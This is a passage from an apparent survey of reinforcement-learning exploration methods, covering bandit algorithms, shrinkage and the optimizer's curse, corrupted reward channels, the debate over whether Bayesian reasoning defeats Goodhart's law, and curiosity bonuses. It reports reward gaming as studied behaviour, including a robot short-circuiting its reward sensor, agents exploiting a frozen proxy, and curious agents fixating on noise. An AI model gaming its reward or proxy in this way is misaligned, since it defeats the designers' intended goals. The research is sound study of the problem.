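The bounds also assume that the agent observes the true reward, although human comparisons can take its place under strong assumptions. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that collects a new preference label in every round, refits its reward model and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The paper proves that the agent's regret grows logarithmically when measured on an objective that penalises moving away from the reference policy. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates,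 so it does not cover misspecification.

Neither UCB1 nor Thompson sampling accounts for how many rounds are left. With one pull left, the agent should choose A, but UCB1 would still choose B, and Thompson sampling would do so 11% of the time. Russo and colleagues make the same point about a gambler playing a machine with many arms until his friends arrive. If he expects to have fewer plays than there are arms, he should settle for the best of the first few he tries.

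Optimism can also lose more reward than it gains when one choice combines many uncertain parts. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows each visitor a list of 100 items chosen from 1,000. Visitors look down the list and click on the first item that appeals to them. The table shows how many expected clicks each rule lost over 20,000 visits, compared with always showing the best list.

| Rule | Clicks lost |
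|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72 |
| UCB1 with its bonus cut to 5% | 115 |
| No bonus | 135 |
| UCB1 | 1,223 |

UCB1 did about nine times worse than using no bonus. It scores a list as though all 100 items were as appealing as the data could plausibly allow, but the agent is unlikely to have underestimated every one. Thompson sampling draws a separate value for each item, so high and low draws tend to balance out. With lists of 10 items chosen from 50, though, a tuned version of UCB1 did better than Thompson sampling, losing 160 clicks rather than 183.

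### Planning long routes to uncertain states

In a Markov decision process, the option that the agent knows least about may be many steps away. A bonus that affected only the next action would be of little use if every nearby action were familiar. The agent can instead include the bonus in its estimates of long-term value. Modirshanechi (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, presents a method by Strehl and Littman that does this. It values action a in state s at

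Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + β/√n(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

R̂ is the average reward observed so far, P̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, and n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in the current state. The constant β sets the size of the bonus. The sum is over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. Since Q appears on both sides, a bonus at one state raises the value of every action that can lead there.

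Suppose a lever is at the end of a familiar corridor, five steps from the entrance. Walking gives no reward, and pulling the lever ends the game. The agent has pulled it once and received nothing. With β = 1, the lever's bonus is 1. With γ = 0.9, heading for the lever is worth 0.9 from one step away, 0.81 from two and 0.59 from the entrance. An agent at the entrance will therefore walk to the lever rather than take a certain reward of 0.5 that ends the game immediately. If it receives nothing again, the lever's bonus falls to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Heading for the lever is then worth only 0.42 from the entrance, so next time the agent takes the 0.5.

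Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, most of the agent's actions are close to optimal. Modirshanechi notes that bonuses shrinking faster than 1/√n lack this guarantee. An agent with a bonus proportional to 1/n behaves more like a Bayes-optimal one, but may stop exploring too soon to meet the stricter standard.

Optimism can also enter through the agent's model of the world. The R-MAX algorithm assumes that any action the agent has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward forever. Once it has enough data about an action, it uses the data instead. If the highest reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.9, an untested door is worth 10 to an agent standing in front of it and 1.2 to an agent 20 steps away. An agent that could stay where it is and earn 0.1 per step, worth 1 in total, would make the 20-step trip even if it earned nothing on the way. UCRL2, another optimistic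 algorithm, considers all the decision processes compatible with the data and plans for the one that would allow the highest reward.

Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to sequential problems. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one decision process, including its rewards and transition probabilities, from its posterior. It works out the best policy for that process and follows it until the episode ends.

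An agent can explore much more effectively by keeping to one policy for a whole episode. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a chain of states, with N steps to either end and only N steps per episode. A reward lies at one end, and the agent initially considers both ends equally likely. If it draws one possibility and acts on it for the whole episode, it reaches an end and learns where the reward is. If it makes a new draw at every step, it moves left or right at random until it happens to reach an end. With N = 20, its chance of reaching the rewarded end in a given episode is about one in a million. The difference was smaller when the agent began with much vaguer beliefs, although redrawing at every step still did worse.

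*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proved one of the first regret bounds for a sequential method not based on optimism. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) improved the Bayesian regret bound from HS√(AT) to H√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the episode length, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. With 100 states, the new bound is ten times smaller. Posterior sampling also did far better than UCRL2 in the 2016 paper's simulations.

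These bounds average over the agent's initial beliefs, so they allow poor performance on some problems. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers later combined posterior sampling with optimism and obtained tight bounds that hold in the worst case.

### Weighing expected loss against information

UCB1 and Thompson sampling try only options that might turn out to be the best. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, show how inefficient this can be. Suppose exactly one of 100 options gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An additional option gives 1/2 if the best option is number 1, 1/4 if it is number 2, 1/6 if it is number 3, and so on, so trying it once would identify the best option.

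UCB1 and Thompson sampling never choose the additional option, because it cannot give a reward above 1/2 and one of the others is certain to give 1. They test the other 100 options one at a time and fail 49.5 times on average. An agent that started with the additional option would lose slightly less than 1 unit of reward in total.

Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses the probabilities of the different actions to minimise

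(expected regret this round)² / (expected information about which action is best).

Information here means the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is about which action is best. With 100 equally likely winners, the entropy is ln 100, or about 4.6, and trying the additional option would reduce it to zero. That option has an expected regret of 0.97, so its ratio of squared regret to information is about 0.21. Each of the other options has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields only 0.056 units of information, which gives a ratio of about 17.5. The agent chooses the additional option first because its ratio is lower.

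The ratio counts only information about which action is best. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, the best policy is to offer the customer every product. An agent rewarded for learning the customer's complete ranking of the products would sometimes withhold the favourite to find out what the customer would choose instead.

Information can also be useful before it changes a decision. Suppose one option succeeds half the time. A second option has an unknown success rate, which is 75% with probability 0.2 and 25% with probability 0.8. After one success, the second option's expected success rate would be 46%, so the agent would still prefer the first. A rule that considers only how the next observation might improve the next choice therefore never tries the second option. But two successes would raise its expected rate to 60%. Information-directed sampling chooses the second option with some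 probability from the start, because even one result provides information about which option is better.

If the ratio never exceeds λ, the agent can have a large expected regret in a round only when it expects to learn a lot about which action is best. It can learn at most H in total, where H is its initial entropy about the best action, so its Bayesian regret over T rounds is at most √(λHT). For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most half the number of actions, or at most 1/2 if each action also reveals the rewards the others would have given. With 100 actions equally likely to be best and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,517 in general and 152 when each action reveals every reward.

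In simulations, information-directed sampling outperformed UCB algorithms and Thompson sampling even on ordinary bandit problems, where those rules were known to work well. But it is harder to compute, because the agent has to estimate how each possible result would change its beliefs. The method also considers only one observation at a time.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent that evaluates whole sequences of exploratory actions, which they call expeditions. The probability that the agent takes the next step of an expedition rises with how much it expects to learn from the expedition, up to a limit that is lower for longer expeditions. The design is meant for environments where the same state may never recur, such as a conversation. Cohen and colleagues proved that the agent's expected future reward approaches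 the best possible in any environment that a computer program could simulate, provided the agent does not become ever more far-sighted. However, the best possible reward is defined as the most that any policy could achieve from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap is compared only with other policies that start inside the trap.

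## Why the most uncertain options are often the most overrated

An agent can favour uncertain options even without an exploration bonus. Large errors produce extreme estimates, so the highest estimate on a long list often belongs to an option the agent knows little about.

Suppose an agent must choose one of 1,000 options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. It has plenty of data on 900 of them, and its errors in estimating their values have a standard deviation of 0.1. It has little data on the other 100, and those errors have a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero in both groups, and the two groups have the same average true value.

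The highest estimate is typically about 1.6 among the familiar options and 2.8 among the unfamiliar ones. An agent that picks the highest estimate will choose an unfamiliar option more than 99% of the time. The true value of that option averages only about 0.56.

A Bayesian agent that knows how large the errors tend to be can allow for them. With normal distributions and a mean of zero, Bayes's rule gives

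expected true value = estimate × s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the errors. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The agent multiplies a familiar option's estimate by 0.25/0.26 = 0.96 and an unfamiliar option's by 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

| | 900 familiar options | 100 unfamiliar options |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of errors | 0.1 | 1 |
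| Typical highest estimate | 1.64 | 2.80 |
| Expected true value of that option | 1.57 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.45 |

After shrinkage, the agent picks a familiar option worth about 1.57. The best of all 1,000 options is worth about 1.62 on average, so a perfect choice would add only about 0.05.

An exploration bonus can undo this. If the bonus is k standard deviations of the remaining uncertainty, the best unfamiliar option scores 0.56 + 0.45k and the best familiar one scores 1.57 + 0.10k. The unfamiliar option scores higher once k exceeds about 2.9. At that threshold, the agent is in effect ranking options by the 99.8th percentile of its beliefs about them.

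Thompson sampling picks an unfamiliar option 10% of the time, because each option is equally likely to get the highest draw before the agent has seen any data. The unfamiliar options it picks have an average true value of about 0.32, even lower than 0.56, because they are usually picked partly due to a lucky draw.

Trying unfamiliar options can be worthwhile if the agent will see the true reward. The top-scoring unfamiliar option has about a 1.2% chance of being better than the top-scoring familiar one, and the agent loses about 1 unit of reward by trying it once. On average, it needs over 500 further rounds to make up that loss.

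*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same model for hiring and college admissions, where a selector may judge some groups of candidates less precisely than others. If the selector takes fewer than half of the candidates and picks those with the highest estimates, too many come from the group with the larger errors. The paper proves that taking the same fraction of each group raises the average quality of the selection. In the example above, about nine of the ten highest estimates belong to unfamiliar options, and the ten have an average true value of about 0.6. Taking the top nine familiar options and the top unfamiliar one raises the average to about 1.2. To apply this quota, the selector must know each option's group, but not how large the errors are.

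### Optimism by design and optimism by selection

An exploration bonus is optimism by design, and designers can remove it by setting the bonus to zero. Optimism by selection can arise without a bonus, because overestimating an option helps it rank first. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest one tends to be too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten such options and 3.24 with a thousand. Considering more options therefore makes the highest estimate less trustworthy, even if each estimate is as accurate as before.

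Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. According to their 2007 correction, a simulation error had made the original figures too low. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, although the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

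The effect can also work against whoever has the most accurate information. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers an auction in which an item is worth the same to all ten bidders and each bids their own estimate. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if all nine others guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

Both sorts of optimism can affect the same choice. Suppose the agent with 1,000 options skips the shrinkage and adds one standard deviation of error to each estimate as a bonus. The top unfamiliar option now scores 3.8 and has an expected true value of 0.56. The bonus accounts for 1 of the difference, and selection accounts for about 2.2. Without the bonus, the score would be lower, but the agent would still choose the same option.

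Lowering an inflated estimate does not always improve the choice. If every option has errors of the same size, shrinkage reduces all the estimates in the same proportion and the same option still ranks first. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore treats estimating a winner's value and minimising regret as separate problems, and shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. In the 900/100 example, shrinkage changes the choice because one group's errors are ten times larger than the other's.

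### Why trying the option may not correct the mistake

Suppose the agent always picks the option with the highest current estimate and, after trying it, replaces the estimate with the true value. Typically, seven or eight unfamiliar options have estimates above the true value of the top-scoring familiar one. The agent tries them, finds nearly all of them disappointing, and loses about 9 units of reward in total before moving on to a familiar option. The regret guarantees for exploration rules depend on the agent correcting its estimates in this way.

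With a frozen proxy, the top unfamiliar option keeps its score of 2.8, so the agent never stops choosing it and loses about 1 unit per round. Even a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs about the errors can overrate the option if it mistakes repeated scores for independent measurements. After a hundred identical scores, it would calculate that the error had shrunk to 0.1 and value the option at 2.7, although it had learned nothing since the first score.

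The agent also can't tell from the scores alone how large the errors are. The unfamiliar options' estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.12. That spread could come from large errors, or from accurate estimates of options whose true values vary more than those of the familiar ones. In the second case, the option that scores 2.8 is worth 2.8. The agent needs evidence from outside the proxy to tell the two cases apart.

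*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may be wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state. The robot will get the same false reading every time it returns to the shower.

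If any pattern of errors is possible, no agent can do well in every case. For each world that fits the robot's readings, another fits them equally well but has the good and bad states reversed. A policy that earns a lot in one world earns correspondingly little in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

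They then made the problem much easier. The agent could reach every state, stay in any of them and never get trapped. There were plenty of good states, and at most two reward readings were wrong. Even so, they constructed cases in which an agent that maximised the observed reward settled permanently on a state with the lowest possible true reward. More surprisingly, so did a Bayesian agent that treated the readings only as evidence and maximised the expected true reward. After visiting every state, it settled on the one its prior suggested was best, and nothing it observed there could reveal the mistake. With 100 unverified states and rewards between 0 and 1, average regret approached 0.99 per step.

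They propose letting the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one room has a faulty sensor. If the agent can check each room only from inside, and reads 0 in the first and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. If each room's sensor can read both rooms and the two sensors agree, the agent knows the readings are right, because otherwise both sensors would have to be faulty. When up to q states may have faulty sensors, the agent can determine a state's true reward by majority vote if it can observe that state from more than 2q states.

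Checking from another state works for errors that depend on where the agent is when it observes. A frozen reward model's errors depend on the response it is scoring, so checking the same response from another state would produce the same score. The agent would need a different source of evidence that doesn't share the model's mistake, such as a new human judgement.

### Confident errors

Shrinkage works in the 900/100 example because the agent knows that its errors on unfamiliar options have a standard deviation of 1. If it believed the standard deviation was below about 0.44, it would shrink those estimates too little and again choose an unfamiliar option. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, 2025) faced a similar problem in online experiments at Meta, where the same results determine which changes win and how much they seem to be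 worth. They note that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the choice of prior under this kind of selection, so they adjust the shrinkage separately for each experiment.

An agent can also make large mistakes about options it considers familiar. Suppose ten of the 900 familiar options have a flaw that the proxy wrongly rewards, which makes their estimates 2 too high. The highest of those ten estimates is typically about 2.8. An agent that doesn't allow for the flaw values that option at 2.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, although the option's expected true value is about 0.75. The Bayesian agent that avoided the unfamiliar options will choose this one. The error comes from a misspecified model, so measuring the agent's uncertainty more precisely wouldn't help.

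Arbuzov's analysis of panels of judges shows that averaging does little to reduce a mistake that the members of an ensemble share. If the correlation between the biases of twelve judges is 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. But random variation falls to 29% of a single judge's, so the panel's score looks much more precise while being almost as biased. Any bias common to all judges remains in full. The effect on the final choice depends on how the bias is distributed across options, since a bias that raises every score equally doesn't change which option ranks first.

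Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrated the problem with an ensemble of neural networks on artificial data. Part of the curve the networks had to learn was hard to fit but had almost no noise. Their predictions were systematically wrong there because regularisation, a standard technique that discourages overly complicated fits, had smoothed them. The networks disagreed little in that region, and the method attributed much of the error to noise in the data. An agent relying on these measurements would conclude that more data was not worth collecting there, even though it would have helped.

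Networks like these failed even though they could in principle have represented the correct curve. When a model can't represent the truth, more data can make matters worse. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes an experiment in which an ensemble and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, had a large training set but priors that excluded the true pattern. Both became highly confident in wrong answers.

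Uncertain estimates can also be too low. The lowest estimate in the 900/100 example usually belongs to an unfamiliar option too. It is typically about −2.8, while the option's expected true value is −0.56, so the agent underrates this option by as much as it overrates the one at the top. If the agent shrinks an estimate correctly, the true value is equally likely to be above or below the shrunken estimate, however uncertain the agent remains.

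An uncertain option can be the right choice on expected value alone. If the true values of the unfamiliar options had a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate among them would typically be about 5.6, and the agent should shrink it only to 4.5. That option would still be far more uncertain than the best familiar one, but it would also be far better on average. How much to discount a high estimate depends on the size of the likely errors relative to the real differences in value, so a measure of uncertainty alone is not enough to determine the discount.

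### Does Bayesian reasoning defeat Goodhart's law?

Since shrinkage removes the predictable disappointment, representing uncertainty properly might be enough to escape Goodhart's law, as the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). He imagines a robot crossing a room. If its designers penalise it only for running over a baby, it will avoid the baby and crush the vases. But the designers could tell it that the baby is one example of what people value, and that about one in six unfamiliar objects matters, with a penalty of 10 for crushing one that does. The robot would then expect to lose about 1.7 for every unfamiliar object it crushed and would take a more careful route.

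The robot could also learn that people underestimate their own uncertainty. Suppose they first say that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, when they would object to the loss of one in three. A robot that noticed the pattern could move straight to one in three. Armstrong concluded that if an AI accounts for all our uncertainty about what we value, there is no Goodhart problem. But he thought it quite possible that the AI's model could not include some of that uncertainty.

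Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied two months later in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* He asked why a weighted average of several roughly correct utility functions would be safe to optimise if each one alone is dangerous. The average might only withstand more optimisation before it failed.

Demski also argued that an agent can ignore the true utility function even when it gives that function substantial weight. Suppose the true function has a weight of 0.4 and two wrong ones have weights of 0.3 each, with all utilities between 0 and 1. A plan worth 0.55 under all three has an expected utility of 0.55. A plan worth 0 under the true function and 1 under both wrong ones has an expected utility of 0.6. The agent prefers the second plan, even though it considers the true function the most likely of the three. The true function would be guaranteed to affect the agent's choices only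 if its weight were above one half. Demski acknowledged that the danger is smaller in practice because plausible candidates will agree about many things.

Demski's other main objection was to realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. When that assumption fails, a Bayesian agent can keep overrating options even after seeing evidence that it does so. Demski preferred to require calibration, meaning that the agent learns to correct systematic errors in its estimates. If options with estimates above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated agent would mark them down and might choose one estimated at 0.989 instead. But the agent has to see enough true values to discover the error, and it may have seen very few for its most extreme estimates.

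Armstrong agreed that realizability was necessary. He planned to define the correct preferences as the result of a specified process, so that a large enough set of hypotheses would include them by definition. He also pointed out that the one-half threshold depends on the utility function having no steep losses. If the second plan in the example were worth −10 under the true function, its expected utility would be −3.4 and the agent would reject it. Demski accepted that such information would reduce the problem, but was not sure it could eliminate the problem entirely.

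Another commenter on the post expected an uncertain agent to prefer plans similar to those people had already approved, because all the plausible utility functions would agree on them. Demski thought this held only for moderate optimisation. There are many more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, and the candidate functions vary more over them, so a powerful search may find one with an extremely high average score that is terrible under some plausible function. The commenter replied that the agent should assume an unfamiliar plan is about as good as the average unfamiliar plan until it has strong evidence otherwise. Shrinkage does this in the 900/100 example. The raw estimates vary more for the unfamiliar options than for the familiar ones, but after shrinkage they vary less than half as much. Correct shrinkage therefore resolves Demski's worry in this simple case, and the dispute is about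 whether an agent could shrink its estimates correctly for plans unlike any that people have judged.

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2021, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. He accepted that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the agent's utility functions leave out something important. For example, an AI that considers only GDP and human survival has no reason to protect happiness, whatever weights it gives the two. But he argued that if the utility functions include all the relevant variables, any good reason for extra caution can be added to the Bayesian calculation as a possible loss with a probability. A commenter objected that this is harder when an opponent chooses the dangers, such as by laying landmines along a vehicle's possible routes, because the driver then has to consider how the opponent will respond to the driver's strategy.

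A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, worked through the mathematics of both positions in *AISC team report* (2023). The team studied soft optimisation, which means deliberately stopping short of the highest-scoring option, for instance by choosing at random from the top few per cent of a trusted range of actions. It found that an agent with ideal beliefs does not need to do this. The agent's expected values already account for the data on which it bases its choice, so choosing the highest one introduces no further bias. In the 900/100 example, the Bayesian agent expects 1.57 and receives 1.57 on average.

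An agent with ideal beliefs may still avoid the highest scores. In one of the team's simulations, some actions were likely to have larger errors than others, and the agent could not tell which. The expected true value rose with the proxy score at first and then fell back towards the overall average, because an extreme score was a sign of a large error. The same thing happens with the 1,000 options if the agent cannot tell which are familiar. An option with an estimate of 1.2 then has an expected true value of about 0.87, while one with an estimate of 2.8 has an expected true value of only 0.56.

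The team doubted that any real agent would have ideal beliefs. An agent that maximises expected value under approximate beliefs is again maximising a proxy, this time for expected value under ideal beliefs. In another simulation, where some actions had much larger errors than others, approximate beliefs were enough to bring back Goodhart's law. The team hoped that Bayesian reasoning would still reduce the damage, but doubted that giving the agent beliefs about the errors in its own beliefs would help much more. The actions that look best tend to be far from those whose true value the designers know, so the agent's choice depends heavily on its initial assumptions about how much to trust the proxy there.

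## Curiosity bonuses and the noisy-TV problem

The exploration bonuses described so far shrink as the agent repeats an action, so the agent has to count its repetitions. Counting is of little use to an agent that sees the world through a camera, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Many designers therefore train a network to predict what the agent will see next, and give the agent a reward, called a curiosity bonus, whenever the prediction is wrong. Prediction errors tend to be large in unfamiliar places, so the bonus encourages exploration. But the errors are also large wherever the world is random, and they never go away there.

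### Rewarding prediction errors

In the common version, forward-model curiosity, the bonus for taking action a after seeing image x is

‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²,

where x′ is the next image. The network φ turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and the network f predicts the features of the next image. Developers train f on the agent's own experience, so its errors fall in places the agent has visited often.

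Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of which were Atari games. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Two other choices of φ worked well: a network with fixed random weights, and a network trained to guess from two successive images which action the agent had taken. The second network's features, called inverse-dynamics features, mostly describe things the agent can affect.

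With inverse-dynamics features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although they never saw the score. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, their rallies grew so long that the game's emulator broke down. The researchers removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying returned agents to the start. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start was familiar and predictable.

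Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents get high scores partly because game designers lay out levels to reward players for finding new things. In games where the score had little to do with novelty, they could do worse than random play.

### Why static keeps paying

Consider one pixel of television static, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability in every frame. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. A model that predicts the average of the n frames it has seen does slightly worse. Its expected squared error is

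0.25 + 0.25/n.

The 0.25 is the pixel's variance, and the 0.25/n comes from estimating the average from a limited number of frames. The expected error is 0.5 after one frame, 0.275 after ten and 0.2525 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25. For a pixel on a poster, which always has the same value, the error is zero after one frame.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, start from the general version of this calculation:

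expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the variance of the outcome. Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the model's average prediction over many training runs, each on fresh data. Prediction variance measures how much the prediction depends on which data the model saw. For the static pixel, the noise is 0.25, the bias is 0 and the prediction variance is 0.25/n. An exploring agent should seek out high prediction variance, since more data will reduce it, but the agent observes only the total error.

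Even a small permanent bonus can outweigh the task reward. Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A bonus of 0.01 per step forever is worth a total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. If watching static gives a larger bonus per step, the agent does better by watching it forever than by reaching the goal immediately. Another frame of static has no value of information, though, because nothing in it could change a later choice.

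*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that bonuses for prediction error may keep rewarding an agent for visiting states whose outcomes are random, even when it already understands those states well. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or missing information can have the same effect even without randomness. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but predicting where each one will land is so difficult that the robot could keep playing with them indefinitely.

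### A television in a maze

Jürgen Schmidhuber described curiosity bonuses in 1991, along with their tendency to draw agents toward randomness. Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment in 2018, using a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

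The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the result more starkly, as an agent that switches channels forever instead of moving.

Burda and colleagues had to build this test because they had not noticed the problem in their games. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found a natural example in the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze and robs banks. The banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, and the agent cannot predict when the dynamite it drops will explode. A curious agent explored the maze at first, then settled into driving in and out of it while dropping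 dynamite.

The agent's score rose while it did this, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. But the area of the maze it covered fell sharply. Researchers often judge a curious agent's exploration by its game score, which would have been misleading here.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a bonus that does not require predicting the future:

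‖f̂(x′) − g(x′)‖².

Here g is a network with fixed random weights, and f̂ is a second network trained to reproduce g's output on the images the agent has seen. The output of g has no meaning and is useful only because f̂ tends to reproduce it well for images like those in its training data and badly for others. The noise term disappears because g always produces the same output for the same image. The bias can disappear too if f̂ has an architecture that can match g exactly.

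The method did very well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The best agent, which received both the game score and the bonus, often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Earlier methods that did not rely on human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half. One agent found 21 rooms using the bonus alone.

Static can still attract this kind of agent because almost every frame is new. A screen of 84 by 84 black or white pixels has about 10²¹²⁴ possible patterns. New frames keep producing errors until the second network learns the first one's output for static in general. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) warn in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the network may never learn this well if the noise is varied enough.

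*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method in a maze where the agent could turn on a screen of white noise from anywhere in the maze. Of the moments the researchers examined, the bonus was highest when the agent was watching the screen. A fixed target removes randomness from the prediction problem, but it does not guarantee that the bonus for static will fall quickly enough to be useful.

### Disagreement between models

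Pathak and colleagues used the variance among the predictions of five forward models as the bonus, so it does not depend on how accurate the predictions are. If many models each averaged n separate frames of the static pixel, their predictions would have a variance of about 0.25/n. As n grew, the predictions would all converge on 0.5 and the bonus would disappear, even though every prediction would still be wrong.

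The researchers checked this with images of handwritten digits. After a 0, the next image was always another 0, and after a 1, it was a random digit from 2 to 9. A bonus for prediction error stayed higher after a 1 than after a 0, while the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero in both cases. In the maze with a television, agents with the disagreement bonus also did better than agents with a bonus for prediction error, but the two did about equally well without the television.

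Because the disagreement bonus can be calculated before the agent acts, the researchers could adjust a robot arm's behaviour directly to increase the bonus. In tests with unfamiliar objects, the trained robot touched an object in about 67% of its attempts. A robot acting at random did so in 17%, and one trained by trial and error with prediction errors as its reward did so in only 1%.

Disagreement does not always fade soon enough to keep an agent from getting stuck on noise. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues gave agents playing Super Mario and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next screen with random photographs. Agents with a disagreement bonus got stuck on this action, although similar agents had resisted noise in a simpler grid world. In Mario, uniform static affected them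 considerably more than photographs did. The researchers suggest that disagreement stops being a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty when the noise source produces many new states.

A disagreement bonus can also disappear while the agent still has something to learn. Jarrett and colleagues note that the models in an ensemble often converge on the same outputs prematurely.

### Subtracting the expected noise

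Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which they call aleatoric mapping agents. One network predicts both the average next image, μ, and the variance of each pixel, σ². The bonus is

‖x′ − μ‖² − η · (sum of the predicted variances),

where η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. With η = 1 and a correct predicted variance of 0.25, the expected bonus for the static pixel is 0.25/n, the same as for ideal disagreement. Unlike an ensemble, this method needs only one model.

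To learn the variances, the network minimises the following quantity for each pixel:

(x′ − μ)²/σ² + λ log σ².

Predicting a higher variance reduces the first term but increases the second. The total is lowest on average when σ² equals the mean squared error divided by λ. In theory, the model therefore treats all the remaining error as noise when λ = 1, and only a tenth of it when λ = 10.

In practice, the method was sensitive to the value of λ. The researchers tested it in the grid world, where one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. With λ = 0.1, the agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it. The researchers think the network tended not to predict uncertainty in this environment because the observations were sparse.

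Performance without noise was a poor predictor of robustness to it. In Mario, the agent travelled furthest without noise at λ = 10, reaching a distance of 1,092, but it reached only 451 with noise. With λ = 1 and the same η, it reached 616 without noise and 715 with it.

A deeper problem is that the network must classify some of its errors as noise before it has learned everything it can. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the network's variance estimates may become less reliable as the agent enters unfamiliar territory. If the network classifies a learnable event as noise, the agent may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

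### Curiosity in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues begin with someone who bets that a die will land on six and loses. The person could not have predicted the loss, but can explain it afterwards by inferring that the die landed on a number from one to five. Someone who did not know the rules could not have explained it. The researchers therefore reward an agent for outcomes that its model cannot explain in hindsight.

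After each step, a network looks at what happened and produces a code, z, that is meant to contain only the unpredictable part of the outcome. Another network then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the previous state, the action and z. The bonus is

(reconstruction error)/λ + (a measure of how much z depends on the state and action).

The second term prevents z from copying the whole outcome, which would make every reconstruction perfect and remove any reason to explore. With static, z can contain the entire frame, because the agent could not have predicted it from anything it knew beforehand, and the bonus falls to zero. If a door always opens onto a blue room, the blue room is predictable from the action, so z should leave it out. The agent keeps receiving a bonus for opening the door until its model has learned what is behind it.

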